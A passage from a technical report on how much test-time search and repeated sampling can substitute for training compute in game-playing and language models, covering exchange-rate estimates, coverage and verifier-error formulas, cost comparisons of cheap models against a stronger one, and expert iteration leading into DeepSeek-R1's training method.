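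Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, repeated and extended these experiments for the research organisation Epoch AI. They found that the amount of search needed to replace training depends on the level of play. Making up for a tenfold cut in training takes about 40 times more search among weak players, but only about five times more among strong ones. At perfect play, search and training can no longer be traded for each other, because only one combination of the two reaches that level with the least compute. Jones's figure of 15 is therefore a rough average across levels of play.

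In the last 500 rating points before perfect play, larger networks alone brought no further improvement and the programs needed more search, which partly supports the optimists. But Villalobos and Atkinson also found that search could replace at most about a 40-fold increase in training compute, in a game with exact rules.

Other games give different slopes. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero programs for Connect Four and for Pentago, in which players try to line up five pieces and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. They describe the relation with the formula

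playing strength ∝ (training compute)^α

where a player twice as strong as its opponent scores two points for every one the opponent scores. They measured an α of 0.55 in both games, which means about 220 Elo points per tenfold increase, compared with an α of about 1.3 for Jones's Hex programs. They could not explain the difference, though they suggest that the games themselves or the networks' design may be responsible. Since the exchange rate depends exponentially on the ratio of two slopes, a value measured in Hex is a poor guide even to another board game.

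Neumann and Gros also varied the size of the network in Connect Four while keeping the test-time compute budget fixed, so a network that needed twice the compute per run got half as many search steps. Larger networks played better despite searching less, but only up to a certain size, which was larger for larger budgets. The best use of a budget was therefore to combine a good network with a fair amount of search.

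### Estimates for language models

Villalobos and Atkinson estimated how much training compute several techniques can trade for inference compute. The table gives their largest estimates, converted from orders of magnitude into multiples.

| Technique | Training compute it can replace | Extra test-time compute |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search in Hex | 40 times | 40 times |
| Many samples, of which only a few can be checked | 10 times | 28 times |
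| Many samples, all cheap to check | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

Both sampling rows come from data on AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that solved programming-contest problems by writing a very large number of candidate programs. When the system could submit only ten of them, it had to predict which were best, and extra samples soon stopped helping. When it could check every program, extra samples kept helping throughout the measured range. The last row also extrapolates well beyond that range. Villalobos and Atkinson have little confidence in it, partly because similar results on mathematics problems leveled off.

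For most language tasks, they expect that using 10 to 100 times more test-time compute can replace about a tenfold increase in training compute. They make an exception for tasks that require particular facts, which a model can't work out if it never learned them. They think developers could replace a 100-fold to 1,000-fold increase in training compute by combining techniques, and they do not expect more than a 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold increase. For comparison, they put the difference between successive GPT models, such as GPT-3 and GPT-4, at about 100-fold.

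Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* gives a similar figure: 10 times more test-time compute is often worth about 3 to 10 times more training compute. This implies an exchange rate of 10 to 100 times more test-time compute for each tenfold increase in training compute. Forethought takes the figure from Jones and from Villalobos and Atkinson, so it is not separate evidence.

### A small model against one 14 times larger

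Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, tested the trade-off between training compute and search in a language model. They used a version of Google's PaLM 2 and 500 problems from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. They trained the model to revise its own answers and trained a verifier to guide a search by judging each step of a solution. They then sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts, and used the method that worked best at each level. The easiest problems gained most from repeated revision, while harder ones often needed a mixture of revision and fresh attempts.

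They compared this small model with one that had about 14 times as many parameters and answered each problem once. To make the comparison fair, they gave both the same total compute over their lifetimes, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Training a model with N parameters takes about 6N FLOP per token of training text, and running it takes about 2N per token. A model M times larger multiplies both costs by M. For the same total, the small model can therefore use

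M + 3(M − 1)/R

times its ordinary test-time compute, where R is the number of tokens the model will generate in its lifetime divided by the number it learned from. Snell and colleagues tried three values of R. With M at 14, an R of 0.16 allows the small model about 260 times its ordinary compute per problem, an R of 0.79 allows 63 times, and an R of 22 allows only 16 times.

On easy problems, the small model generally did better than the larger one, even with the smallest test-time compute budget. On medium problems, it did better when R was low, because the compute saved on training then gave it a large budget for each problem. On hard problems, the larger model usually did better, and on the hardest, extra test-time compute barely helped.

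Search can help the small model only on problems it sometimes solves. If it solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a few hundred attempts will probably include a correct answer for the verifier to find, but if it succeeds once in a billion, 260 attempts will almost certainly all fail. "Hard" in this experiment also means hard for this model. A better-trained model would occasionally solve some of the same problems, and search could then improve its results further. How much training search can replace therefore depends on how much training the model already has.

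Some details of the comparison favoured the small model. The larger model got no extra test-time compute, and the main comparison used the correct answers to sort problems by difficulty without counting the compute used for the 2,048 attempts. On the other hand, the search methods were crude. Without a way to select the best version, the revising model turned about 38% of its correct answers back into wrong ones. The experiment therefore shows that search can sometimes replace 14 times more training, but it does not reliably establish how much training search can replace for later models.

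### Token counts from newer models

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, looked for the same trade-off in a set of models that includes the reasoning models released since late 2024. He wanted to know whether governments could limit dangerous capabilities by limiting training compute, which would be difficult if search could easily replace it. He combined public benchmark results with estimates of each model's training compute.

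Ruiloba Portilla's clearest figure comes from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. To score 70%, the best models trained with about 10^25 FLOP generated 111,300 tokens over the whole test, while the best models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. He calls this a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would mean about 25 times as many tokens, but his figures give a ratio of 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude.

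The corrected ratio is very close to Jones's 15, but the two measure different things, because the corrected ratio counts tokens and a smaller model uses less compute per token. By the usual rule for efficient training, a model trained with a tenth of the compute is about a third of the size, so each of its tokens takes about a third of the compute. The smaller models would then have needed 14.4 times as many tokens but only about 4.6 times as much compute. Actual models often depart from that rule, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

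The data are also observational, since nobody took one model and varied only its training compute. The models differ in age, design and training data, and only some had learned to reason at length. For each range of token counts, Ruiloba Portilla averaged the ten best scores, so the two ends of a curve may represent very different kinds of model. The training compute of most commercial models is an outside estimate.

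A comparison within one model family avoids some of these problems. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and the larger model had about nine times as much training compute. It scored higher at every token count. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much as the smaller model from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, a test of agents that use software tools, the smaller model gained more. The larger model's advantage mostly appeared on harder benchmarks, which fits Snell and colleagues' result. But each gain is estimated from only two settings, low and high reasoning effort, so the exact ratios deserve little weight.

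Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by half-year of release, and in every group scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens. That number has grown on most benchmarks, so newer models can benefit from longer reasoning, but the gain from each tenfold increase in tokens shows no consistent trend. His analysis leaves out repeated sampling, which might let search replace more training compute on problems whose answers are easy to check.

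### When less training saves compute overall

Whether training less and searching more saves compute overall depends on how many queries the model will answer. Suppose that training a model takes 10^26 FLOP and answering a query takes 10^15, which is about 5,000 tokens from a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token. A tenfold cut in training then requires 15 times more compute per query for the same performance. For q queries, the totals are

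- full training: 10^26 + 10^15 × q
- a tenth of the training: 10^25 + 1.5 × 10^16 × q

The cut saves 9 × 10^25 FLOP in training and adds 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP to each query. It therefore reduces total compute only if the model answers fewer than about 6.4 billion queries.

Popular chat services reach such numbers quickly. In Villalobos and Atkinson's example, 300 million people each send one query a day, which adds up to 6.4 billion queries in three weeks. If the exchange rate were 100 instead of 15, the limit would fall to about 900 million queries, which the same users would reach in three days.

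Each further tenfold cut pays off only for much rarer use:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Compute per query (FLOP) | Saves compute over the row above if there are fewer than |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 10^15 | |
| 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^16 | 6.4 billion queries |
| 10^24 | 2.25 × 10^17 | 43 million queries |
| 10^23 | 3.4 × 10^18 | 290,000 queries |

A scientific project that needed a million queries would use the least total compute with the third row, about 80 times less than with the first. This assumes that the exchange rate holds over two tenfold steps and that somebody trains a model only for this project. In practice, a company that has already trained a large model for the public can also use it for research, so choosing a smaller model would save no training compute. Search is then more useful for getting better answers from the large model than for replacing it with a smaller one.

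### Training small models for heavy use

Developers can also do the opposite and use more compute in training so that each query needs less. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that a given amount of training compute produces the best model when there are about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, a rule named after their model Chinchilla. A smaller model can reach the same quality if it trains on much more text, which researchers call overtraining. This takes more training compute, but each later answer takes less because, as Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* explains, the compute needed to process a token is proportional to the size of the model.

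*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) calculates that a developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model, and expects it to process two trillion tokens in use, would reduce total compute by 17% by training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer instead.

That calculation assumes one answer per question. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, asked which model to train if it will make many attempts at each problem. A smaller model makes weaker attempts but can make more of them for the same compute. Roberts and colleagues fitted two formulas to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. Under both formulas, the best choice was a much smaller model trained on far more text than the Chinchilla rule prescribes.

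The researchers then compared actual models, giving each the same compute for training and the same compute at test time. On a test of simple reasoning, the best overtrained model had 37 million parameters, was trained on roughly 3,000 tokens per parameter, and solved 57.9% of the problems. The best model trained by the Chinchilla rule had 901 million parameters and solved 18.4%. The test-time compute allowed the small model about 27 attempts at each problem and the large model one. Overtrained models did better on all eight tasks, and they still did better after further training on task examples, which the researchers tried on three of the tasks.

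This result overstates what a user would gain, because a problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct, even when nobody could tell which one. The tasks were also simple, and some scores were tiny. On one set of science questions, the overtrained model scored 0.14% before the further training, and the model it was compared with scored 0.07%. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems have. There may also be a limit to how far a model can shrink. Ruiloba Portilla cites work by Huang and colleagues, which found that models below a certain size cannot learn rare and complex tasks, however much data they receive.

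Overtraining changes how training compute is divided between model size and text without reducing the total. Both models in Roberts and colleagues' comparison used the same amount of training compute. Planning for search can therefore make a given amount of training compute more useful, and exchange rates between training and search compute measured on models built to answer once may understate what search can do with models built for it.

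### Replacing several generations of models

Suppose the exchange rate of 15 held without limit. A generation of GPT models is about two tenfold steps of training, so replacing one would take 225 times as much compute per query, and replacing three would take about 11 million times as much. For an ordinary query of 10^15 FLOP, that is about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, or roughly 1/9,000 of a 10^26 FLOP training run. A laboratory could use that much compute on an important question. At a rate of 100, however, replacing three generations would take 10^27 FLOP for a single query, ten times as much as that training run.

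At the favourable rate, compute would not stop anyone from using search to skip several generations, but nobody has shown that the exchange continues that far. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* says that it often works over a few orders of magnitude, with diminishing returns beyond that. The measurements on language models mostly cover about one tenfold step of training. The estimate of three tenfold steps, or one and a half generations, comes from extrapolating results on programming problems whose solutions are easy to check, and it requires a million times more test-time compute.

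The evidence therefore suggests that search can replace about half a generation of training compute on many reasoning tasks, and perhaps a whole generation where the task divides into smaller steps or the answers are easy to check. Some of the measured curves had not flattened when the experiments ended, so search might be able to replace more. But others flattened within the measured range, and performance barely improved on the hardest problems Snell and colleagues tested.

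Villalobos and Atkinson expect the amount of training that search can replace to stay constant or shrink as models grow, except perhaps where answers are easy to check. If they are right, search gives a roughly fixed lead. People who pay for it can use some of the next model generation's abilities early, but the abilities of the generation after that still require more training.

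## Repeated sampling and the need to check answers

Repeated sampling is the simplest kind of search, because the attempts are independent and nobody has to judge a half-finished solution. It succeeds if at least one attempt is correct and the system submits a correct one, and researchers can measure these separately. Villalobos and Atkinson's two estimates for sampling, one for when every answer can be checked and one for when it can't, differed by a factor of 100.

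### How coverage grows with more attempts

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one is correct is therefore

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of being correct, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one correct answer, and 500 attempts give 99.3%. Each further attempt reduces the chance that all of them are wrong by the same factor, so increasing the number of attempts about a hundredfold can take a model from rarely solving a problem to almost always solving it.

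Coverage of a whole benchmark usually rises much more slowly, because its problems differ in difficulty. For example, suppose an invented benchmark has five equal groups of problems, which a model solves in 30%, 3%, 0.3%, 0.03% and 0.003% of attempts. The last column shows coverage if the model instead solved every problem at the average rate of 6.7%.

| Attempts | Group with p = 3% | Group with p = 0.03% | Whole benchmark | All problems equally hard |
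|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.03% | 7% | 7% |
| 10 | 26% | 0.3% | 25% | 50% |
| 100 | 95% | 3% | 45% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 26% | 65% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 95% | 84% | 100% |

Each tenfold increase in attempts adds just under 20 points to the mixed benchmark, because the model can then solve roughly one more group of problems. Real benchmarks show a similar pattern. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, which solves problems from the MATH set in 27% of attempts on average. If all the problems were equally hard, the model would solve 96% of them within ten attempts. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

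Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out the general rule. The shape of the curve depends on how many problems have a success rate close to zero. If the density of problems near zero is proportional to p^(b − 1), then for large k

−ln(coverage) ∝ k^(−b)

When coverage is high, the left side is roughly the share of problems still unsolved. Ten times as many attempts halve that share if b is 0.3 and cut it to a tenth if b is 1. The slope therefore depends on both the model and the benchmark, so a benchmark with more very hard problems will have a flatter curve even if the model stays the same. Schaeffer and colleagues also showed that estimating b from the spread of success rates takes at most a hundredth of the samples needed to fit the curve directly.

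### Up to 10,000 attempts per problem

Most later work on repeated sampling starts from *Large Language Monkeys* (Bradley Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024). The researchers drew up to 10,000 answers per problem from models of several sizes on school mathematics, programming contests and formal proofs. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, rose smoothly with the number of attempts for almost every model. Gemma-2B, a very small model from Google, solved 0.02% of the contest problems in one attempt and 7.1% in 10,000.

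On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from software projects, a DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of issues in one attempt and 56% within 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Repeated sampling could also save money. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

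Within a family of models, the coverage curves had similar shapes on a logarithmic axis and differed mainly in where they started. Raising coverage from one level to another required multiplying the number of attempts by about the same factor for small and large models. This is roughly what we would expect if a fixed multiple of attempts could make up for a given difference in training. But the Pythia models solved no contest problems in 10,000 attempts, probably because they were trained on little code.

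Some of this coverage may come from guessing. A Pythia model with only 160 million parameters raised its coverage of MATH from 0.27% to 57%, but the graders looked only at the final answer. Brown and colleagues checked 105 worked solutions with correct answers on GSM8K, a set of easier school problems, and found valid reasoning in more than 90% of them. These solutions came from a larger model, and the check did not measure how often a tiny model's single success in thousands of attempts was luck.

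The SWE-bench result also depends on a generous assumption, that the tests used to grade the attempts are available to pick out the successful one. A programmer with a new bug usually has no such tests. For 11.3% of the SWE-bench issues, the tests could also give different results for the same solution. For 35 of 122 contest problems, the contest benchmark's tests rejected solutions that it listed as correct.

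### Choosing one answer

A user needs one answer rather than a collection that contains a correct one somewhere. The chance of getting it is

success = coverage × chance of selecting a correct answer when one exists

Where a computer can check every answer, as with formal proofs, the second factor is close to 1 and higher coverage raises the success rate. For mathematics problems in ordinary language, Brown and colleagues tried the usual substitutes for such a check. *Majority voting* submits the most common final answer. *Best-of-n* submits the answer scored highest by a reward model, which is trained to rate answers. They also combined the two by weighting each vote by the answer's score.

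All three methods leveled off at around 100 samples. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000, but accuracy with the selection method that gained most rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. By the formula above, that method's chance of selecting a correct answer when the samples included one fell from 49% to 42%.

Voting levels off because it picks the answer that the model gives most often. Suppose 5% of a model's answers to a question are correct and 20% contain the same mistake. With ten votes, the correct answer may win by luck, but with ten thousand it will almost certainly lose to the mistake. Voting helps when the correct answer is the most common one, even if it gets well under half of the votes, but it can't help with the rare correct answers that large samples add.

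### A verifier that makes mistakes

Many verifiers judge each answer separately and either accept or reject it. Let a be the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and s the chance that the verifier accepts it at all. If the system submits the first accepted answer, Iyengar's formula for its success within N attempts is

success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, so success can never exceed a/s, the share of accepted answers that are correct.

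Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, and a verifier accepts every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones. In 10,000 attempts, the model will produce about 100 correct answers and 9,900 wrong ones. The verifier will accept all the correct answers and about 99 of the wrong ones, so just over half of the accepted answers will be correct.

| Attempts | At least one correct answer | Submitted answer is correct |
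|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 44% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 50% |

The verifier's mistakes hardly matter for the first ten or so attempts, but after a thousand they account for nearly all of the failures, and further attempts don't help.

The limit also falls as problems get harder. If the model solves the problem in only 0.1% of attempts, an answer accepted by the same verifier is correct 9% of the time. For accepted answers to be correct 90% of the time on the original problem, the verifier could accept only about one in every 900 wrong answers. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) studies the effect of verifier quality with artificial verifiers that reject about 25%, 50% or 75% of incorrect programs. On a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, even the strictest of these would leave 96% of the accepted programs wrong. Search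 on very hard problems, where people most want to use it, therefore needs a verifier that almost never accepts a wrong answer.

Rejecting correct answers does less harm than accepting wrong ones, because a system can keep sampling until the verifier accepts a correct answer. But it matters when the system has few attempts. Iyengar reports that a model used to check software fixes rejected enough good ones to reduce the success rate of a single attempt from 32.5% to 25.1%.

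### Weak models and weak tests

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) turned this limit into an argument against relying on sampling. They used two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. The original tests are thin, and other researchers had already written much more thorough ones. Stroebl and colleagues used the thin tests to choose among a model's programs and the thorough tests to check whether the chosen program worked.

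Programs from weaker models passed the thin tests and then failed the thorough ones more often than programs from stronger models did. One such program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the thin tests because they contained only whole numbers. If a strong model's accuracy on its first attempt is higher than a weak model's accuracy among the programs that pass the thin tests, the weak model cannot catch up with any number of attempts. Several of the models tested were in this position compared with GPT-4o.

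Iyengar, working partly from the same data, found that the thin tests accept about 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs, compared with 1.5% of those from the much weaker Vicuna-7B. Both this and the previous finding can be true, even though they look like opposites, because GPT-4o writes far fewer wrong programs. For example, if the weak model were right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. But the strong model's mistakes are harder to detect, so tests that were good enough for one generation of models may not be for the next.

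Stroebl and colleagues also considered the harm a wrong answer can do. They gave a system one point for a correct program and subtracted four for a wrong program that passed the tests. The best number of attempts was then five or fewer for all four models they scored this way, even if computing was free. This is because a model solves the easy tasks within a few attempts, so further attempts mostly go to hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. If a wrong program could do enough harm, as it might in security software, it is best not to let a weak model try at all.

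The argument about the limit is sound for any verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers. The level of the limit depends on the tests, and much of the measured effect came from a subset of tasks with especially poor tests. The tasks were short, and humans had written the tests. The researchers tried several penalties besides the four-point one, and with smaller penalties some of the weaker models kept gaining for many more attempts. The experiment also left out systems that revise a program after it has passed.

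### What better verification can do

The natural response is to build better verifiers. Formal proof is the clearest case, because a proof checker accepts no wrong proofs, so the limit disappears and only coverage matters. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest translating informal mathematics into Lean, though someone must then check that the formal statement means the same as the original.

Other researchers try to reduce a verifier's errors rather than eliminate them. *T1* (2025) lets small models use software tools to filter out wrong solutions, and proves in a simplified setting with two possible answers that a less noisy verifier always makes best-of-n more accurate. *Critique to Verify* (2025) trains a verifier with reinforcement learning. It reports that the verifier chose better than majority voting on mathematics problems and still worked with 16 candidate answers after being trained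 with eight. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that a judging model selects better among AI agents' long action records when it uses a finer scale, scores each record several times and rates separate criteria. So the plateau that Brown and colleagues found in 2024 was partly due to the reward model and voting rules they used.

These results do not show that a learned verifier stays reliable when choosing among a very large number of answers. With best-of-n, as the number of attempts grows, the chosen answer's score approaches the top of the verifier's range, and the success rate approaches the share of correct answers among those with the highest scores. A verifier can be accurate when choosing among 16 answers and still give its highest scores to a rare kind of mistake. That mistake would seldom appear among 16 answers but would often be selected from 10,000. KataGo's blind spot similarly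 caused it to lose despite an enormous search.

Asking more judges helps only when they make different mistakes. Iyengar tested eight language models as judges of answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Using the majority of nine judgments instead of a single one changed the system's success rate by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. On the science questions of GPQA, the judges made the same mistakes less often, and using nine judgments added 4.8 points when there were 64 answers to choose from.

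Even the better verifiers can be good in one subject and poor in another. Weaver, a method that combines the scores of many weak verifiers, chose a correct answer for 86% to 93% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81% for the judges. On GPQA it chose correctly for only about 43%, fewer than a single judgment did. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025), which presents a theory combining the limits of verification and coverage, emphasises that a perfect verifier would still leave the problem of coverage.

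Different models tend to fail on the same problems, which limits how much mixing them improves coverage. When Iyengar combined samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on MATH, success rose by 1.6 points, compared with the 5 points expected if the models had failed independently.

### Five cheap models with every call priced

Most of these studies count samples or computation but ignore the cost of selecting an answer. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) priced every model call, including those for judging and criticism. Their benchmark, SELF-POT, has 350 tasks: 60 in mathematics, 100 in programming and 190 for agents that operate software. They finalized the tasks before running any methods, then compared five cheap reasoning models with Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, which answered each task once.

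In the main parallel method, a cheap model writes three answers, then reads them and picks one. This may use up to four times as many tokens as a single answer. Each of the five models attempted the same 100 programming tasks once, for 500 attempts in total. Yang and colleagues saved all the programs, so they could later apply other selection rules to the same candidates.

| How the system chose a program | Correct, of 500 | Change from answering once |
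|---|---|---|
| Answering once | 419 | |
| The model judges its three programs | 376 | −8.6 points |
| The same, but submits the first non-empty program if judging fails | 437 | +3.6 points |
| Most public examples passed | 453 | +6.8 points |
| A perfect choice | 457 | +7.6 points |

With the original judging rule, three programs and a judge did worse than a single program, mainly because the judging stage often returned no valid choice. This happened in 64 of the 81 cases where a correct program existed but the system failed to submit it. The system also failed in 44 of the 359 cases where every program was correct and any valid choice would have succeeded. Keeping a finished program when judging failed recovered 61 submissions without extra computation and turned a loss of 8.6 points into a gain of 3.6. Someone who saw only the first result might have concluded that these models do not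 benefit from search.

The best rule used test results instead of the judge. Each programming task came with a few public examples of inputs and correct outputs, and the system ran the three programs on these and chose the one that passed the most. This cost between 12% and 49% less, depending on the model, because it needed no judging calls. In the 98 cases with both correct and incorrect programs, the rule chose a correct one 94 times, compared with 78 for the judge with the backup rule.

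This result can be reconciled with Stroebl and colleagues' results, even though public examples are limited tests. With only three attempts, few wrong programs can pass by mistake, and Iyengar's formula predicts that even a mediocre verifier does well with so few. The result is weak evidence about what would happen with thousands of programs. Yang and colleagues also ran each combination of model, method and task only once, and they tried the alternative rules on saved programs after the main experiment, so someone should repeat the comparison with new tasks.

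In mathematics there were no public examples to run, and the gains were smaller and more expensive. The best of the cheap models was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash:

| System | Accuracy on 60 problems | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one answer | 76.7% | $0.051 |
| The same, three answers and a majority vote | 83.3% | $0.144 |
| The same, three answers and a judge | 86.7% | $0.176 |
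| Claude Opus 5.5, one answer | 95.0% | $0.103 |

DeepSeek with search thus cost 71% more than Opus and made more than twice as many mistakes. Even perfect selection among DeepSeek's three answers would have solved only 54 of the 60 problems, while Opus solved 57. DeepSeek's price per output token was about a seventeenth of Opus's, but a single answer cost half as much, which implies that DeepSeek wrote roughly eight times as many tokens. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, which are about half as high, the method with a judge cost $0.088 per problem and was a reasonable choice for someone willing to accept lower accuracy.

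These figures are uncertain because they come from only 60 problems. DeepSeek's gain of six problems over answering once is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study. Judging had a small and uncertain advantage over voting. On the 292 sets of mathematics answers available from the five models, a judge with a backup rule submitted 186 correct answers, while voting submitted 182 and cost 12% to 21% less. Qwen3-Next gained nothing from its judge. It produced a correct answer to 38 problems but submitted correct answers to only 30, compared with the 31 it had solved by answering once.

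In programming, the strongest case for sampling fails when cheaper alternatives are included in the comparison. GLM-5 went from 66 correct programs to 87 with three attempts and public examples, at about $0.31 per task, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 99 with a single answer for $0.013. Another cheap model, gpt-oss-120b, appeared to beat Opus 97 to 93 with two attempts, but Opus's programs had been missing a standard software library. With the library installed, Opus scored 99. A large gain from search may therefore only mean that the model was a poor choice.

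### No method wins everywhere

In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025), Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty compared several ways of using extra computation on the same problems. They generated more than 30 billion tokens with eight open models on questions from three mathematics competitions and GPQA Diamond. No method was best for every model and level of difficulty.

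Whether short or long reasoning is more reliable can depend on the model. When DeepSeek-R1 made several attempts at the same hard problem, its shorter attempts were correct 61% of the time and its longer ones 48%. For Qwen3-32B, the shorter attempts were correct 22% of the time and the longer ones 45%. Voting only among the shortest answers would help DeepSeek-R1 and hurt Qwen3-32B. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference to how developers trained the models, though they did not test this by training the same model in two ways.

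They also found that widening the beam search either did not improve results or made them worse. Beam search extends several partial answers at once and keeps those to which the model gives the highest probability, so it has no separate measure of quality. Its failure is evidence against searching by probability alone, but weaker evidence against tree search with a good value function.

Revising an answer had almost no effect on SELF-POT's mathematics and programming tasks. In 320 runs, a model criticised its own first answer and could then rewrite it. Two wrong answers became correct and two correct ones became wrong. On the agent tasks, neither sampling nor revision raised the average score.

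Iyengar proposes choosing the method by running a small trial. He takes a set of tasks with known answers, measures how often the models succeed and how often the verifier errs, and calculates how to divide the budget between samples, models and checking. On new tasks from the same benchmarks, this came within 0.8 points of the best division, whereas every fixed rule he tried, such as always using the strongest model, lost 2.5 points or more in at least one case. The trial requires similar tasks with known answers, which are easy to find for competition mathematics but much harder to find for an open research question.

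## Training models on the results of search

Sampling a thousand answers to one problem doesn't help a model solve the next one unless developers also train it on what the search found. If that training generalizes, the model may need only ten attempts to find an answer that used to take a thousand.

### Expert iteration in Hex and Go

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, introduced expert iteration for the board game Hex. It pairs a fast neural network, the "apprentice", with a slow tree search, the "expert", and repeats four steps:

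1. The network plays against itself, which supplies a large set of positions.
2. The tree search, guided by the network's policy, works out a better move in each position.
3. The researchers train the network to predict what the search preferred.
4. They put the improved network back into the search, which makes the search stronger too.

DeepMind independently developed the same cycle for AlphaGo Zero and used it again in AlphaZero. The cycle needs both search and a network because, as *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains, a search finds strong moves in one position but learns nothing that applies to others, whereas a network can generalise.

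In the chess puzzle, the policy gave the winning queen sacrifice a probability of 1%. Suppose a search of 1,600 simulations ends with 960 visits to the sacrifice, 480 to the capture and 160 to the check. The network then trains towards probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The network won't learn these exactly, but if it gives a similar sacrifice 20% next time, the search will try that move within the first few simulations instead of after about 150. The search can then use the remaining simulations to look further ahead.

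Training a network on the share of search visits each move received works better than training it only on the move the search chose. Anthony and colleagues compared the two and found that the networks predicted the search's choice about equally well, but the one trained on visit shares was about 50 Elo points stronger. Confusing two moves does little harm when they are almost equally good, and the visit shares indicate which moves are close.

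In the Hex experiments, one round of the cycle made the search much stronger. After training on 400,000 positions, the network without any search won 87 of 162 games against the search it had imitated. When a network trained this way guided the search, the guided version beat the original in 97% of games, a lead of about 600 Elo points. The guided search ran at half the speed, but this mattered little, because doubling the original search's simulations gave it a win rate of only 56% against the unmodified version, or about 40 points.

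Anthony and colleagues also compared expert iteration with a *policy gradient* method, which has no tree search. The network plays whole games, and training makes its moves more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. Expert iteration learned faster and more steadily, and it reached stronger play. This is probably because tree search provides a separate training target for each move, while the policy gradient method adjusts every move in a game based on the final result.

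### What the cycle needs

The cycle can continue only while the search plays better than the network alone. If the search is 400 points stronger and training passes on half that advantage, the network gains 200 points in that round. Progress can stall if the search stops finding improvements or the network cannot learn them. The network failed to learn them in earlier work on Atari games, where a network trained on 800,000 moves from a tree search still played far worse than the search.

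Training on search results also requires a way to catch the search's mistakes. Otherwise, training makes the model more likely to repeat a mistake, and the next search starts from it. In a game, the final result exposes many of these mistakes. AlphaGo Zero's developers also required each new network to beat the old one before replacing it, and they added random noise to the policy at the start of each search so that no move would be permanently ignored. KataGo's blind spot shows that such precautions can fail when neither player in the training games can exploit the mistake.

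Many tasks have no final result to learn from. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, a relative of expert iteration, for these tasks. It breaks a hard question into easier ones, has the current model answer them, combines the answers, and trains the model to produce the combined answer directly. Once the model can answer such hard questions directly, they can serve as parts of still harder ones.

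Iterated amplification uses no external reward, so in principle it could help with legal strategies and research plans that nobody can score. But the published experiments used simple algorithmic tasks. If each part of a legal strategy looks sound but the whole is bad, the method has no independent result that would reveal the problem.

### How o1 and DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason at length

The simplest version of the cycle for a language model works without a search tree, as in STaR, a method from 2022. The model writes out solutions, developers keep those that reach the correct answer, and the model trains on them. OpenAI used reinforcement learning on a much larger scale for o1, released in September 2024. It published a chart showing that accuracy on competition mathematics rose with both training compute and test-time compute, but it gave few details of the method. The Chinese company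 DeepSeek described its own method in much more detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

DeepSeek's researchers started with a model of 671 billion parameters that had learned only to predict text. They trained a first version, R1-Zero, without any worked solutions by humans. For each question the model wrote 16 solutions, and a program compared the final answers with an answer key or ran the code against tests. The training method then gave each solution an advantage:

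advantage = (its reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

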